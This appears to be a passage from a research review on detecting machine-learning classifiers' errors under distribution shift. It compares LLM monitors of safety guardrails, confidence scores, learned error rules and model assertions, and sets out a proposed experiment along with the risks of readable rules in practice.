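The benefit was largest for the weakest guardrail because the gain equals the monitor's accuracy minus the guardrail's. A guardrail gives one of two answers, so if one is wrong, the other must be right. Predicting whether its decision is correct therefore amounts to classifying the message. If GPT-5.4 correctly judges 84% of Granite Guardian's decisions, reversing the decisions it rejects would produce a guardrail with 84% accuracy. A monitor that stayed at 83% would add 25 points to a guardrail with 58% accuracy and 14 points to one with 69%, but it would lower the accuracy of one with 90%.

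Three guardrails are too few to establish a trend, especially because two have almost the same accuracy. GPT-5.4 added slightly more to GPT-OSS-Safeguard than to Qwen3Guard, even though Qwen3Guard was slightly less accurate.

The results suggest that a monitor transfers better when it uses knowledge from outside the source data. GPT-5.4 had knowledge from outside the 12 source datasets, although it may have seen some of these public datasets in training. The extra models behind the GPS rules were trained on the same tracks as the model they checked, so they are more likely to share its gaps. On new data, a rule based on outside knowledge, such as a physical limit on speed, therefore has an advantage over a rule found by searching the source data.

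Faulkner and colleagues also found that the smaller monitors' probabilities were poor estimates of accuracy, with an average mismatch of at least 20 percentage points for every monitor. The probabilities were more useful for ranking decisions. A user could reduce the error rate to 15%, compared with 33% to 44% for all decisions, by keeping only the 38% to 52% of decisions that the best monitor ranked highest.

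However, finding the cut-off for a 15% error rate requires labels. Faulkner and colleagues advise users to choose it from tested results instead of relying on the probabilities themselves. Without labels from the new data, a user can rank the decisions but cannot tell how far down the list to trust them. The same problem affects δ in the weather experiment.

### Rules and confidence scores

A confidence score is the obvious alternative to an error rule, since most classifiers already produce one, and it is hard to improve on. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared many ways of detecting an image classifier's errors and found that ordinary softmax confidence did best overall. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites later evaluations in which more elaborate scores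 rarely did better, and a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift in which no score was best in every setting.

A search found no study that compares learned error rules with confidence scores on the same shifted data. The comparison by Kricheli and colleagues did not include the main model's confidence scores or shifted images.

Results from different studies cannot fill this gap, because F1 depends on how often the model is wrong. If a model is wrong on 80% of its inputs, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.40 if it is wrong on 25%. This makes it hard to compare the rules for GPS tracks with the statistical method in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020), which trains a second model to disagree with the main one as much as possible and predicts an error wherever the two differ. On shifted pictures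 of digits and objects, that method found errors with an F1 of 0.885 to 0.985, about the same range as the rules.

The closest evidence comes from *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020). Model assertions are short programs that developers write to check a model's inputs and outputs. One flags a car that appears in a video, disappears in the next frame and then returns. Another checks whether a self-driving car's camera and laser sensor detect objects in the same places. A third flags heart readings that switch rapidly between normal and abnormal, because medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal for the diagnosis.

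Between 88% and 100% of the cases that each assertion flagged were real errors. These errors often had confidence scores in about the top 10%, so a developer using a confidence threshold would have to flag around 90% of all outputs to catch them.

Some of these checks should still work when the data changes, because they depend on how the world works. A car does not vanish for a thirtieth of a second in any city, although something may briefly hide it from the camera. The video example already involves such a change, because developers had trained the detector on still images.

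But Kang and colleagues chose assertions for faults that developers had already noticed. Their results show that readable checks can find errors that confidence scores miss. They do not show how many errors confidence scores find that the checks miss, or whether rules learned automatically from labelled mistakes would do as well.

### A direct comparison

The missing experiment would need a classifier, labelled source data and several labelled target datasets, whose labels would stay hidden until the end. It could run as follows:

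1. Learn the error rules from source examples that the classifier did not train on, and fix all settings without using target labels.
2. Apply the rules to the target data and count the predictions they flag.
3. Flag the same number of predictions by taking those with the lowest confidence.
4. Reveal the target labels and count the errors that each method caught.
5. Repeat for a change in the mix of inputs, a change in the labels and new classes.

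Each method should flag the same number of predictions, because a method can catch more errors simply by flagging more. The test data should also include some ordinary examples, since users may not know which inputs have changed. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) compares confidence scores on mixtures of ordinary and changed inputs, so researchers could add error rules to that comparison.

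Rules could be worth using even if they found fewer errors than confidence scores did. Suppose a model makes 200 errors in 1,000 predictions. The rules flag 100 predictions, of which 60 are wrong, and the 100 predictions with the lowest confidence include 70 errors. The two sets share 50 predictions, 45 of which are wrong, so the rules add 50 flags and 15 errors to those that confidence found. The developers could instead raise the confidence threshold to flag the 50 predictions with the next lowest confidence. If those contain only ten errors, the rules provide information that confidence does not, but if they contain 20, raising the threshold would be better than using the rules.

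### What people can do with a readable rule

Even if a rule detects no more errors than a confidence score, people can compare its condition with what they know about the new data, which they can't do with a confidence threshold of 65%. An engineer who plans to use the GPS model in a country with faster trains can see that the speed condition will flag correct "train" labels as errors, and can raise its limit before anyone collects new labels.

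Developers can also use a readable condition to decide which data to collect. If a rule flags portable X-rays of patients over 70, the hospital can label some of those images and check whether the rule still works there. With 100 flagged and 100 unflagged images, chance would rarely shift the measured difference in error rates by more than 14 percentage points, so the hospital could confirm a gap as large as 50% versus 15%.

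A condition such as "the separate bus model rejects the track" is less useful in this way because the engineer does not know why that model rejected it.

The best evidence that people use such rules well comes from developers. Error rules led engineers at Facebook to repair two models. Kang and colleagues used flagged cases to choose which examples to label for further training, and report that this cut labelling costs by up to 40% compared with choosing the examples with the lowest-confidence predictions. Both groups could test the repaired model afterwards, so a misleading rule would mainly have wasted their time.

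A doctor who has to accept or reject a single prediction doesn't get that second chance. The students who used rules to predict a model's outputs did well, but they weren't asked to find errors, and Adebayo and colleagues found that other kinds of explanation often failed to alert people to shortcuts. Xi and colleagues left testing their rules with people for future work. None of these studies measured whether people made better decisions when shown flagged predictions from shifted data.

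A readable rule could do harm after it stops working, because it can still sound plausible. For example, a doctor might distrust a diagnosis because "the scanner is portable and the patient is over 70." If the hospital has since bought better portable scanners, the doctor may reject correct diagnoses, and the rule's wording would not show that it is out of date.
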